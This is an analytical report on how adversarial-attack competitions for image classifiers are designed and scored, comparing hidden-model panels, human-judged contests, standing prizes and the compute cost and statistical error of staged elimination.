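The top six teams scored 1.3 to 1.7 points lower on the secret models than on the known ones, and their order stayed the same apart from one tie. This suggests that none of them had tuned much more closely to the known models than the others. But the published table lists only these six, so it would probably leave out a team that over-tuned badly. The drop doesn't measure over-tuning either, because the secret models may have been harder to fool. An organiser can check this by running a standard attack on both panels. If its score falls by the same amount, the new models are harder.

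The two panels were also quite similar. All 30 models were trained on adversarial examples, and five of the 13 secret CIFAR-10 models came from one 2021 paper that had also supplied one of the known models. The secret stage therefore tested whether attacks worked on more models of the same kind, but could not show how well they would work against an unfamiliar defence.

### What a contest loses without new defences

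Dong and colleagues chose these models because they were the strongest available, gave consistent answers and had usable gradients. This allows a clean comparison of attacks, but it excludes the defences that most need testing by independent attackers, such as new ones whose gradients may be masked. Since nobody could enter a model, successful attacks gave teams no reason to build better defences during the contest.

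With the models fixed, the contest largely rewarded efficient search. Each attack could use an average of 100 gradient calculations per image. The third-place team, S3L, found that about half the images were easy to attack, about 40% were nearly impossible, and the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Its program therefore began with a five-step attack that allowed changes larger than the contest's limit. If that failed, the program skipped the image and saved the remaining gradient calculations for others. If 90% of images need only five calculations each, the other 10% can have 955 each.

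This is a useful skill for anyone who tests models on a budget, but it is different from finding a new weakness. After the contest, the organisers set up a benchmark that includes the five best attacks and accepts new models and attacks. Researchers could then test later defences against the winning attacks, although the original entrants no longer had a prize to compete for.

A fixed panel also reduced the computing time needed for scoring. Each attack had at most three hours on a V100 graphics processor for 15,000 pair-images, or 0.7 seconds each. In the 2018 challenge, an attack could take 90 seconds per pair-image on an older processor, mostly because it had to send queries one at a time.

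### Changing the images too, with human judges at the end

Alibaba and Tsinghua also ran a 2021 contest with no limit on how much entrants could change an image (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*). The organisers took 15 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and divided them into three sets of 5,000. Entrants altered the first two sets on their own computers and uploaded the results. For the seven-day second stage, the organisers replaced both the images and the three target models. Finalists had to submit their programs, which the organisers ran on the third, private set.

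During the first two stages, a program multiplied the attack's success rate by two measures of image quality. One compared the altered images as a group with the originals, and the other compared each altered image with its own original. In the final, five people looked at each successful pair, voted on whether the picture still showed the same thing, and rated its quality.

The human ratings changed the ranking. Team GoodAdv had the lowest machine score of the eventual top five in the first stage and the second lowest in the second stage, but came second in the final. Its attack mostly changed fine detail, where people barely notice changes.

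Twenty finalists with 5,000 images each could produce 100,000 pairs. If five people answered both questions about each pair, that would take up to a million judgements. Judging every submission this way would be impractical, but using machine scores to choose the finalists risks excluding attacks that people would have preferred. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by admitting the ten teams with the best machine scores and ten more that experts chose from the lower-ranked teams.

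The winning team, AdvRandom, built its own version of a hidden panel by making adversarial images with eight classifiers and checking them on eight others. Its program increased the permitted change in steps until the second group gave the true label a probability below 1%. This let the team estimate how large a change would fool an unknown model, without distorting every image more than necessary.

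### How much a hidden model counts

Secret opponents have little effect on the ranking if most of the points come from known ones. One example is the 2025 challenge on attacking deepfake detectors, which are classifiers meant to distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. The organiser, the IPLab laboratory at the University of Catania, used four detectors, releasing two and keeping the other two secret until the evaluation. A team earned between 0 and 1 point for each altered image that a detector classified as real, depending on how similar the image was to the original.

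The winner scored 2,740 points. An attack that fooled both released detectors on all 1,403 images would have scored 2,806, even if it never fooled either hidden detector.

Two of the top three teams published their results for each detector:

| Detector | Second place, UNIST | Third place, Fraunhofer SIT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, released | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121, released | 99.9% | 98.0% |
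| ViT-B/16, hidden | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 using frequency data, hidden | 9.7% | 3.9% |

*Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third-placed team's score was 2,589 on the released detectors and rose only to 2,679 with the hidden ones. The team had trained a substitute detector with the same design as the hidden ViT-B/16, but fooling the substitute did little to help them fool the real one. *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the UNIST entry. The UNIST team's substitute also shared the hidden model's design, but it recognised only about 70% of the fake images. After the contest, the team found that leaving it out would have raised their score from 2,709 to 2,747.

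The organisers, Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), write in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* that the top two entries showed superior transferability, "even against Vision Transformers", which include ViT-B/16. The UNIST team's 1.5% doesn't support this, but the winner probably did much better. The organisers give image similarities of 0.74 to 0.93 for the top three, and the other two teams report 0.92 and 0.93, so the winner's was presumably 0.74. The winner's score of 2,740 then implies about 3,700 successes, roughly 900 more than were possible against the released detectors alone. By this estimate, the winner fooled the hidden detectors about a third of the time.

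It still finished only 31 points ahead of UNIST, because the larger changes that helped it against the hidden detectors lowered its score on the released ones. If only the hidden detectors had counted, the top three would have scored about 670, 140 and 90. An organiser who wants to reward transfer should therefore rank attacks only by their scores on the hidden models and use the known ones for practice.

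The 2026 edition made the hidden part of the panel larger. IPLab's *AADD-2026* describes eight trained classifiers, of which teams received two, although it also mentions scoring on six. The organisers scored only one set of 1,600 altered images per team, so no team could adjust its attack to the hidden classifiers by trial and error. They also compressed the images at random before scoring, much as social media sites do. The winner scored 5,562, the runner-up 4,726 and the third team 2,846. If an image could again earn at most one point per classifier, the two released classifiers could have supplied at most 3,200 points, so the top two teams must have fooled some of the hidden ones.

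### A hidden model that entrants can test repeatedly

The CVPR 2026 AdvML challenge used a hidden model differently. It tested vision-language driving systems, which answer questions about a road scene from six camera images, but its panel design would work equally well for image classifiers. In the first phase, entrants attacked a known system, DriveLM-Agent. In the second, the organisers supplied 200 new scenes, added a hidden system called Dolphins, and averaged the scores on the two systems.

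*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team rose from 18th to second between phases, while the leader of the first phase finished fifth. The best score also rose, from 56.8 to 76.6. But teams could revise their attacks between phases, and the 18th-placed team had switched to a method designed for transfer, so adding the hidden model may have changed what teams built as well as revealing which earlier attacks were too specialised. Zhang and colleagues caution that the scores alone can't separate the effect of the hidden model from other causes.

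Teams could submit twice a day, which allowed up to 40 submissions over the 20 days of the second phase. If a contest returns the average each time, entrants can work out the hidden model's score:

hidden score = 2 × average score − known score

A team that gets 60 on average and measures 50 on the known model can infer that it scored 70 on the hidden one. A team that repeats this can tune its attack to the hidden model without knowing what it is. Scoring only one submission, as IPLab did in 2026, prevents this but gives teams no chance to correct a mistake.

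A single hidden model is also a small sample. If an attack's success rate on one model is typically 20 percentage points away from its average over many such models, an average over 15 models will typically be off by about 5 points. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this error.

### A prize for the first model that nobody breaks

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest without a panel in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The organisers would publish a model's code and weights and pay a small prize to the first team that broke it. Half of the total prize money would go to the first model to stay unbroken for 90 days, and the other half would go to attackers.

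The task was to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. Attackers could submit any picture, including a new photograph, so there was no original to compare it with. A model could abstain, but it lost if it confidently called even one unambiguous bird a bicycle, or the reverse.

A model that abstained on everything would never make such a mistake, so to be eligible, a model had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. It could abstain on the rest, and on any number of the attackers' pictures.

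People had to decide what each picture showed, because there was no original image to supply the true label. At least three people would judge each picture, and all had to be certain. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings and toys did not count. Defenders could appeal to a review board. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also recheck every picture the judges had rejected, because a single wrong rejection could give the prize to a broken model.

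New models also had to withstand every adversarial picture that attackers had already submitted. This rule works like a hall of fame of images, and it stops a team from resubmitting a broken model with a trivial change. Checking takes longer as the collection grows. The rules let a model take up to a minute per picture on one graphics processor, so 10,000 old pictures could take a week. A model could also pass by memorising the published pictures and abstaining on anything similar. The rule is therefore only an entry test, and the model would still have to withstand new attacks.

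A loose speed limit creates another loophole, because a slow model's mistakes take longer to find. Suppose a model makes a confident mistake on one ordinary picture in a million. At 100 pictures a second, an attacker trying pictures at random could expect to find a mistake in about three hours. At one picture a minute, the same search would take almost two years on one processor. An organiser can avoid this with a tighter limit, such as the 40 milliseconds used in 2018.

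The review board would choose which models carried a prize, or a team could put up the prize for breaking its own model and get the money back if nobody succeeded. Prizes funded by teams would help pay for the contest. But if the prize for breaking a model is small compared with the defender's winnings, an attacker who found a flaw might earn more by keeping quiet and taking a share of those winnings. That would be risky, since another team could find the same flaw at any time.

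Surviving for 90 days is strong evidence of robustness only if capable people keep trying to break the model. If a flawed model has a 20% chance of being broken each week, it has about a 5% chance of lasting 13 weeks. With ten such models under attack, the chance that at least one survives is about 43%. An organiser should therefore publish how many teams attacked the winning model and how many models had prizes on them.

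### The two-sided contest apparently never ran

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up in which models faced three fixed sets of altered pictures. They warned that a model could easily pass without being robust, and showed how with a few lines of code. Adding random noise to the input confused the Boundary Attack, and returning only 0 or 1 instead of a probability hid the information that another attack needed.

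The warm-up opened in September 2018. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato reached 100% on all three sets, according to the contest's own GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The page still describes the main contest as upcoming. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the page dates that status to April 2020, when the organisers were checking the entry and "preparing to launch". Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a catalogue entry updated in December 2025, shows no code changes after 17 September 2020. There is no record of a prize being offered on a model or of an attacker being paid, so the two-sided phase almost certainly never took place.

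The 90-day rule, the judging and the payments therefore remain untested.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Main costs | Adaptation during the contest | Comparing results over time | What winning means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of current leaders, as in 2018 | Re-scoring everybody at each refresh | Models and attacks adapt to each other | Difficult, because the opponents change | Best result against strong rival entries |
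| Known models, then secret ones, as at CVPR 2021 | A few hours of computing per attack | Attacks adapt to the known models, which never change | Easy for as long as the panel stays in use | Highest average success on models the organisers chose |
| Hidden models and one scored submission, as in IPLab's 2026 challenge | One evaluation per team | None based on scores | Easy if the models stay secret | Best transfer to models the team couldn't test |
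| Standing prize, as Brown and colleagues proposed | Human judges, prize money and long-term staff | Attackers study each published model, and defenders learn from published attacks | Difficult, because survival depends on how hard people try | Nobody showed a confident mistake within 90 days |

A panel of current leaders is still the best main design for a contest between models and attacks, because it is the only one in which both sides keep improving against each other. The organiser could add a few secret models as a fixed reference panel. For example, each refresh could test the 20 best attacks against three secret models on 200 images, with the scores withheld until the contest ends. This would add 12,000 pair-images per refresh, about 6% of the work of re-scoring 100 models and 100 attacks. Entrants couldn't tune to these models as they could to the published baselines.

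After the contest, the organiser could publish the winning model and offer a standing prize to the first person who fools it with changes below a fixed size on a fixed set of images. A program can measure the size of the change and compare the labels, so the prize wouldn't need the panel of human judges. Publishing the model would also give attackers white-box access to the winner, which they didn't have in the 2017 or 2018 contests.

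## Staged elimination and its cost

A panel of current leaders stays up to date only if the organisers regularly test the whole field. In 2018 they did this by staged elimination, testing every entry on a few images and the survivors on more.

### The 2018 procedure

Brendel and colleagues give these steps for a refresh round:

1. Close submissions for 72 hours.
2. Run every attack against every model on 10 secret images, and estimate a rough score for each submission.
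3. Keep the better half of the models and the better half of the attacks.
4. Run the survivors against each other on 20 images, and again keep the better half of each side.
5. Repeat until ten models and ten attacks remain.
6. Run these against each other on 200 secret images. The five best models and five best attacks form the new panel.
7. Re-score every submission, including the eliminated ones, against the new panel on the 200 validation images.

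The final round worked the same way but ended with 500 new images.

This procedure leaves two details for the organiser to fill in. The published scoring formulas use a panel of five opponents, which doesn't exist until step 6, so the early rounds need their own formulas. The simplest option is to score each submission against all the opponents still in the contest. The organiser also has to decide how to get from 100 to 10, because halving gives 50, then 25, then 12 or 13.

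### From 925 GPU-days to 82

A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. If an attack uses all 1,000 queries and the model takes the full 40 milliseconds to answer each, attacking one model on one image takes 40 seconds. Testing 100 models against 100 attacks on 200 images requires two million of these runs, which take 80 million seconds, or about 925 GPU-days. Brendel and colleagues give the same figure for a full evaluation, and estimate that the staged version would take at most 82 GPU-days.

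They don't break the 82 down by round, but their rules allow a reconstruction:

| Round | Models × attacks | Images | Pair-images | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 × 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 46.3 |
| Second | 50 × 50 | 20 | 50,000 | 23.1 |
| Third, if the images double again | 25 × 25 | 40 | 25,000 | 11.6 |
| Last | 10 × 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 9.3 |

The total is 90.3 GPU-days with all four rounds, or 78.7 if the organisers picked the best ten straight after the second round. Neither matches 82. A third round on only ten images would bring the total to 81.6, but the image sets are supposed to get larger each round, so the published steps don't show which schedule the organisers intended.

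The choice makes little difference to how much computation is saved. Brendel and colleagues write that a full evaluation would have taken "orders of magnitude" more computation, but by their own figures it takes about 11 times as much.

An organiser can save more by making each set of images include the previous one. The second round then needs only ten new images, the third 20 and the last 160, and the total falls from 90.3 to 71.1 GPU-days. However, any luck that survivors had on the first ten images still affects their scores in later rounds.

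### Where the money goes

The first round takes more than half the money and has the fewest images. This follows from halving both sides at once, which leaves a quarter of the pairs. If the number of images grows by a factor *g* each time, then

cost of round *r* = cost of the first round × (*g*/4)^(*r* − 1)

With *g* = 2, each round costs half as much as the one before. All the rounds together cost less than twice as much as the first, however many there are, so an organiser who needs to reduce the total cost has to start by making the first round cheaper. With *g* = 4, every round costs the same.

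These are the costs in GPU-days of some possible schedules, each ending with ten models and ten attacks on 200 images:

| Images in the first three rounds | First | Second | Third | Last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40 | 46.3 | 23.1 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 90.3 |
| 10, 40, 160 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 9.3 | 148.1 |
| 5, 20, 80 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 9.3 | 78.7 |

The last schedule takes less compute than the first and uses twice as many images to test the 25 strongest submissions on each side, but it eliminates half the field based on five images.

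Doubling the images each round offsets the halving of the attacks. A model that survives to the third round faces 100 attacks on 10 images, then 50 on 20, then 25 on 40, which gives 1,000 results each time. The total computation therefore falls only because fewer models survive. The evidence about each model still improves, because 1,000 results on 40 images depend less on the choice of images than 1,000 results on 10.

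Halving only the classifiers or only the attacks halves the number of pairs, so doubling the images per pair keeps the total computation the same. Sequential halving, a standard method for finding the best of many options on a fixed budget, works this way. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes algorithms of this family that divide the budget equally between the stages, and credits sequential halving to *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013).

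There is also a case for doing much of the testing at the start. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (Li, Jun and colleagues, 2026) uses about a third of the testing budget to test all candidates equally. With 100 candidates, seven further rounds share at most another third, and the rest goes to whichever candidates then look best. The large first batch gives every good candidate a fair amount of testing before the method starts to favour some over others. But the method is designed to find any one candidate that clears a target. A contest has to rank the best submissions, so it needs more of its evidence at the end.

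The CVPR 2021 contest, in which only attacks competed, against fixed models, used more computing time as the number of teams fell. In the second stage, testing each of the 100 teams once would take up to 300 hours on a V100 graphics processor, since each attack was limited to three hours. In the final, Dong and colleagues tested two attacks from each of 20 teams on ten times as many images, which took up to 1,200 hours if the time limit grew in proportion.

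### Cheaper ways to make the first cut

The organisers of the 2018 contest already had a score for every submission, from five opponents on 200 validation images. They could have used these scores to drop the lower half of the models and the lower half of the attacks without any extra computation, then used the 46.3 GPU-days saved to test on more images later. Testing the remaining 50 models and 50 attacks on 40 images, then 25 of each on 80, then the last ten of each on 200, would take 78.7 GPU-days.

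Leaderboard scores may be misleading because they depend on the old panel and the reused validation images. An attack that does badly against the current five models might do very well against the next five. Dropping only the lower half reduces the risk of eliminating strong submissions, and the organiser could also readmit a few of the eliminated ones at random. Readmitting five classifiers and five attacks would increase the computation for the 40-image round by about a fifth.

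*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that first eliminated participants by testing their entries against fixed opponents. The contest used bank transaction records instead of images, and the models predicted which customers would default on a loan. In the first phase, the organisers tested each of the 649 submitted attacks against the same known model, so the number of tests grew only in proportion to the number of submissions. The ten best participants on each side then entered two programs or sets of altered records each, and the organisers ran all 400 pairings. They did this twice, then stopped because the second run brought negligible improvement.

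Their results also show that such a cut can select for the wrong skill. In the first phase, attackers had full access to the model. Its score fell from about 0.69 under the organisers' simple attack to about 0.25, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the second phase, the attackers didn't know the models, and even the leading attacks had only a slight effect. The first phase had selected people who were good at attacking a model they could inspect. An organiser who makes the first cut against fixed models should at least give attacks the same access to them as in the later rounds.

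### Re-scoring and daily scores cost more than elimination

The 82 GPU-days apparently exclude the re-scoring in step 7, which takes up to 93 GPU-days, more than choosing the panel took. The organiser could halve the re-scoring time by re-scoring only the submissions that survived the first round and listing the others below them. Teams in the lower half would then get no new score until they submitted again.

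Together the two jobs take about 175 GPU-days. Finishing both within the 72-hour freeze would require 59 GPUs running continuously, and the 48-hour freeze proposed by Brendel and colleagues would have required 88. Choosing the panel takes only 28 GPUs over the same 72 hours, so an organiser with fewer than 59 could reopen submissions once the panel is known and finish the re-scoring afterwards.

Scoring submissions as they arrive uses much more compute. A single leaderboard score takes 1,000 pair-images, or up to 11.1 GPU-hours, so the 3,000 submissions of 2018 could have used up to 1,389 GPU-days, about 17 times as much as one elimination.

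Submission quotas therefore also limit the organisers' compute use. A team that used its full allowance of five submissions a day in one track could have consumed up to 245 GPU-days of the organisers' compute over the contest, about as much as three eliminations. The original plan of one submission a day would have capped this at 49 GPU-days.

The idea behind staged elimination can also reduce this computation. The organiser could test each new submission on 20 images first and continue to all 200 only if it looks likely to reach the upper half of the leaderboard. A submission that stops early uses 1.1 GPU-hours. If half of the 3,000 submissions had stopped there, the total would have fallen by 45%. Their teams would have received only a rough score, but a team whose model is far behind the leaders probably doesn't need a precise one.

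### What $65,000 could buy

Amazon donated $65,000 of cloud computing to the 2018 contest. The rules named the K80 processor, and Vantage's *p2.xlarge* page lists an Amazon machine with one K80 at $0.90 an hour. At that price, the donation would buy about 72,000 GPU-hours, or 3,000 GPU-days. NVIDIA reported that Google had cut its price for a K80 to $0.45 an hour, though that was for a processor attached to a virtual machine.

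The table below estimates the most that the contest could have spent on answering queries, assuming 100 models and 100 attacks in each large evaluation:

| What the organisers ran | GPU-days | Cost at $0.90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 leaderboard scores | 1,389 | $30,000 |
| Elimination in two refresh rounds | 164 | $3,500 |
| Re-scoring after both | 185 | $4,000 |
| Final round, ending with 500 images | 96 | $2,100 |
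| Total | 1,834 | $39,600 |

The donation easily covers this. It would barely have covered the refresh every two weeks that AIcrowd announced, because seven refreshes instead of two would have raised the total to about $58,500.

### Which figures are ceilings

The figures of 925 and 82, and every estimate based on 40 seconds per pair-image, assume that attacks use all their queries and that models take the full time allowed to answer. Many matches must have been much shorter. For example, the winning targeted team's published procedure makes three queries, which take a model at most 0.12 seconds to answer.

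A match could last longer than 40 seconds, because that figure leaves out the attack's calculations. At the attacks' time limit of 90 seconds per pair-image, a leaderboard score takes 25 hours instead of 11.1, one elimination takes about 185 days instead of 82, and the total in the table rises to $89,100. These figures are for an attack and a model that share a processor. If each had its own, the total would double.

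The donation therefore covers all the work in the table if matches use no more than about 66 GPU-seconds per image on average. According to the proposal, the organisers also had their own processors to use if needed. They have published the size of the donation but not how much of it they used.

Startup time adds the most per image in the early rounds. If a program loads once per match and uses its full allowance of 100 seconds, that adds 10 seconds per image in the first round and half a second in the last. With 10,000 matches in the first round, loading alone could take 11.6 days. An organiser can avoid most of this by keeping a model loaded while successive attacks run against it, which is safe because the rules forbid models from keeping any memory of earlier inputs.

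The estimates are too low because they assume too few submissions. The 2018 contest had 352 participants in the model track and 159 in the two attack tracks combined. If each participant had one working submission in a refresh, the first round alone would take up to 259 GPU-days. Doubling the number of submissions on both sides quadruples the compute for every elimination round but only doubles the compute for leaderboard scores. In a large enough contest, elimination would therefore use the most compute after all.

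### Contests without queries

The 2017 contest needed no elimination because its attacks did not query the models, so Kurakin and colleagues had to run each attack only once. At the limit of 500 seconds per 100 images, running all 156 attacks on 5,000 images took at most 45 machine-days. Running them separately for each of the 107 models would have taken up to 4,830 machine-days.

The labelling work still grew with the number of pairs, because every model had to process the images from every attack. That made about 835,000 batches of 100 images. At 500 seconds per batch, this would also take 4,830 machine-days, or 48 days on the organisers' 100 machines. The models were much faster than that. The winning model took a median of 51 seconds per batch, and if that was typical, the labelling took about five days.

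Loading programs may have taken up much of that time, since the 2017 limits included startup. In a 100-by-100 contest with 200 images, the attacks would make only 20,000 altered images. If the models stay loaded and take 40 milliseconds per image, all 100 could label every altered image in less than one GPU-day in total. Making the images would take another 1.2 GPU-days at the 2017 limit of five seconds each. A full evaluation without queries would then take about two GPU-days, compared with 925 if attacks could make 1,000 queries per image.

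An organiser can also avoid elimination by lowering the query cap, because the compute needed to answer queries is proportional to the number allowed. With a cap of 100 queries, a full evaluation of 100 models and 100 attacks on 200 images would take up to 93 GPU-days for the models' answers, not much more than the staged version took with a cap of 1,000. However, attacks would have far less chance to adapt to each model.

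## How elimination removes the wrong submissions

Staged elimination will sometimes drop a submission that a full evaluation would have kept. This can happen by chance, because ten images may suit one model better than another. It can also happen because eliminating an attack raises the scores of the models it would have beaten. Testing on more images reduces random errors but doesn't correct for the missing attack.

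### Errors from testing on few images

Suppose that the smallest change needed to fool a model varies from image to image in a roughly normal (bell-shaped) way, with standard deviation σ. If the model's score is the median over *n* images, its typical error is

standard error ≈ 1.25 × σ ÷ √*n*

This gives 0.40σ for 10 images and 0.28σ for 20. A model whose true score is 0.5σ above the cut will therefore fall below it about 10% of the time with 10 images and 4% of the time with 20.

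These figures assume that the organiser draws the images at random, that the model faces the same attacks throughout, and that the cut is at a fixed score. They also depend on a normal distribution. For example, the model described earlier is fooled by a change of 0.1 on 98 of 200 images and needs a change of 3 on the other 102. Its true score is 3, but on ten random images it would score 0.1 about 35% of the time.

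The best model is usually safe because it is far above every cut. The table below shows the estimated risk of elimination for two strong models under the schedule reconstructed for 2018. The estimates assume that the true scores of 100 models are also normally distributed, with an invented standard deviation of 0.4σ.

| Chance of being dropped | 100 to 50, on 10 images | 50 to 25, on 20 images | 25 to 10, on 40 images | At any of the three cuts |
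|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Fifth-best model | 5% | 8% | 23% | 33% |

The fifth-best model belongs on the new panel but has a one-in-three chance of being eliminated before the last round. Its risk of elimination rises each round because the cutoff moves closer to it faster than the extra images reduce the measurement error.

### Why every submission should get the same images

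Some photographs are easier to attack than others. If the competition tests two models on the same photographs, much of the luck in which photographs were chosen affects both models equally and cancels out when we compare their scores.

Suppose the distances for two models on the same image have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores were averages, ten shared images would compare the models as precisely as 20 separate images for each model. With medians, the correlation between scores falls to (2/π) × arcsin(0.5), or one third, so ten shared images are only as precise as 15 separate ones. In a large field, the cutoff also shifts with the difficulty of the images drawn, which lowers the 10% risk above to about 6%.

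*Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019) uses the same idea to find the most central point in a dataset. It estimates each candidate's average distance to the other points from a random sample, and it uses the same sample for every candidate to make the comparisons more accurate.

Sharing images has a less welcome consequence for attacks. In the first round, each attack produces 1,000 distances, from 100 models on 10 images. But a photograph that is easy to attack on one model tends to be easy on the others, so these are not 1,000 independent results. For an average, the equivalent number of independent results is

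effective results = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *N* is the number of results, *m* is the number of models per image and ρ is the correlation between two results on the same image. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 results are worth about 33. Adding another 900 models would leave the figure at 33, because there would still be only ten images.

### What sequential halving guarantees

Statisticians study elimination as a problem about slot machines, or "arms". Each arm has an unknown average payout, and a player with a fixed number of pulls has to find the best one. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, set out the sequential halving method of Karnin and colleagues in these steps:

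1. Divide the budget of *T* tests equally between log₂*K* rounds, rounded up, where *K* is the number of candidates.
2. In each round, test all the remaining candidates equally often.
3. Keep the better half, and repeat until one candidate is left.

With 100 candidates and 7,000 tests, the competition runs seven rounds of about 1,000 tests each. Each candidate gets 10 tests in the first round, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, the same numbers of images as in the 2018 schedule. In the final round, the last two candidates get 500 each.

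Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, give the method's guarantee for results between 0 and 1:

probability of missing the best ≤ 3 × log₂*K* × exp(−*T* ÷ (8 × H₂ × log₂*K*))

H₂ measures how difficult the problem is. Each candidate except the best has a ratio, its rank *i* divided by the square of its gap to the best candidate, and H₂ is the largest of these ratios. Many rivals at a moderate distance can therefore make the problem harder than one close rival.

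In the 2017 model scores, for example, the runner-up was 2.9 percentage points behind the winner, which gives 2 ÷ 0.029², or about 2,400. The model in 24th place was 8.1 points behind, which gives 24 ÷ 0.081², or about 3,700. H₂ could be as high as 13,000, depending on the scores of the models in between.

Suppose each test in that contest had run a model on one altered image, chosen at random from all the attacks and images. For a 95% chance of finding the winner, the formula for halving requires between 1.2 and 4.2 million tests, compared with 76 million in the full evaluation. Parupudi and Ghatak's formula for testing everyone equally requires 1.9 million. The guarantees therefore show that random sampling would have needed far fewer tests than the full evaluation, but not that halving would have needed fewer than equal testing. Parupudi and Ghatak note that halving does much better when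 the best candidate has one close rival and the rest are far behind, while equal testing does slightly better when all the rivals are equally far behind.

Other elimination schedules may do better. Successive rejects, an older method, drops one candidate at a time. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) explains that the method's guarantee is the best possible on the hardest problems, apart from a factor of 400 in the exponent. In principle, then, another method might have needed only 1/400 as many tests. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) narrowed this gap for normally distributed results with a schedule that moves more of the testing to the final rounds. On the hardest problems, the revised schedule's error falls at least 11/12 as fast as any method could achieve, while the original approaches only a quarter of the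 best rate as the number of candidates grows. In one of the paper's experiments, dropping candidates more aggressively at the start made the results worse.

Khair and Komiyama also point out that original sequential halving ranks candidates only on results from the current round, while successive rejects counts earlier results too. A contest organiser can include the earlier results without any extra testing. By the third cut, a model has faced 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 images, and using all of them lowers the fifth-best model's risk of elimination at that cut from 23% to about 17%. The survivors' earlier scores are on average slightly too good, but this matters less for choosing which models continue than for announcing a result.

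### Choosing five submissions instead of one

A refresh round must choose five opponents on each side. *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure selection mistakes. The probability of correct selection counts any error as a failure, even choosing the sixth-best candidate instead of the fifth-best. The expected opportunity cost measures how much worse the chosen group is, on average, than the true best group. This second measure is more relevant for choosing a panel, since the sixth-best attack is probably almost as good a test as the fifth. In the final round, though, such a swap can decide who gets a prize.

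Their method concentrates tests on candidates that could still fall on either side of the cut. Staged elimination tests all survivors equally, including obvious leaders. An older method, successive accepts and rejects, stops testing candidates that are clearly good enough. A contest can't simply do that, because it also needs the leading models as opponents for the attacks.

Evidence is mixed on whether elimination is a good strategy. Goldberger and Rudi write that methods that choose each test based on the current results often beat it in simulations. Wang and colleagues report better numerical results for elimination when there is only one winner to find, and note that competing methods usually require knowing in advance how hard the problem is.

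All these guarantees assume that the candidates' true scores stay the same. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh, 2016) makes the usual assumptions that each candidate's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that one candidate is strictly the best. An organiser who drops only models can come close to meeting these conditions, because every remaining model still faces the same attacks. If the organiser also drops attacks, the distribution of a model's distances changes from round to round, and the best model against the remaining attacks may not be the best against all of them. Running more tests against the remaining attacks doesn't fix this, because it only measures more precisely how the models perform against those attacks.

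### When a missing attack changes the winner

The table below shows how this can happen, using invented numbers. Each number is the smallest change that an attack needs to fool a model. We assume this number is the same for every image, so there is no sampling error.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c | Model's score (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 6 | 2 |
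| Model 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Attack's score (median) | 2 | 2.2 | 6 | |

Model 2 wins when all three attacks take part. Attack c has by far the worst median, because it works well only against model 1. If the organiser drops attack c, model 1's score rises from 0.5 to 3 and model 1 wins, even though attack c is known to fool it with a tiny change to the image.

The problem comes from combining the two scoring formulas. An attack gets a good median by working against many models, but a model's score depends on whichever attack hurts it most. Attack b has a better median than attack c, but removing b would not change any model's score, because attack a is at least as good against every model. The organiser therefore keeps b and drops c, even though c determines which model wins.

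This happens only if model 1 survives the first cut. If the organiser dropped the worst model and the worst attack at the same time, model 1 and attack c would both go, and model 2 would still win. But suppose there are three more models, and attacks a and b can fool each of them with a change of 0.4, while attack c needs a change of 6. Model 1 is now in the better half of the six models and attack c still has the worst median, so the error returns.

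Even the final round of 2018 could have eliminated the wrong submissions. Brendel and colleagues tested every model against every attack on only the first ten images, and from the second round on, the scores depended on which opponents had survived.

It is hard to tell how often specialised attacks cause such errors in practice. In tests by Xie and colleagues, removing two of the attacks helped the 2017 winner, and both ranked high enough to survive halving. But the tests used only the five best attacks, so they could not have revealed a specialist ranked lower.

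The closest theory comes from game-playing programs that judge a move by the opponent's best reply. Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026), in *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*, study how to find the move with the best worst case. They warn that if a program stops considering the most damaging reply to a weak move, the move can look stronger than it is. Their algorithm usually drops one reply at a time, but it removes a move and all its remaining replies together when all of those replies have the largest estimated gap. A weak move is therefore unlikely to remain after its most damaging reply has been dropped.

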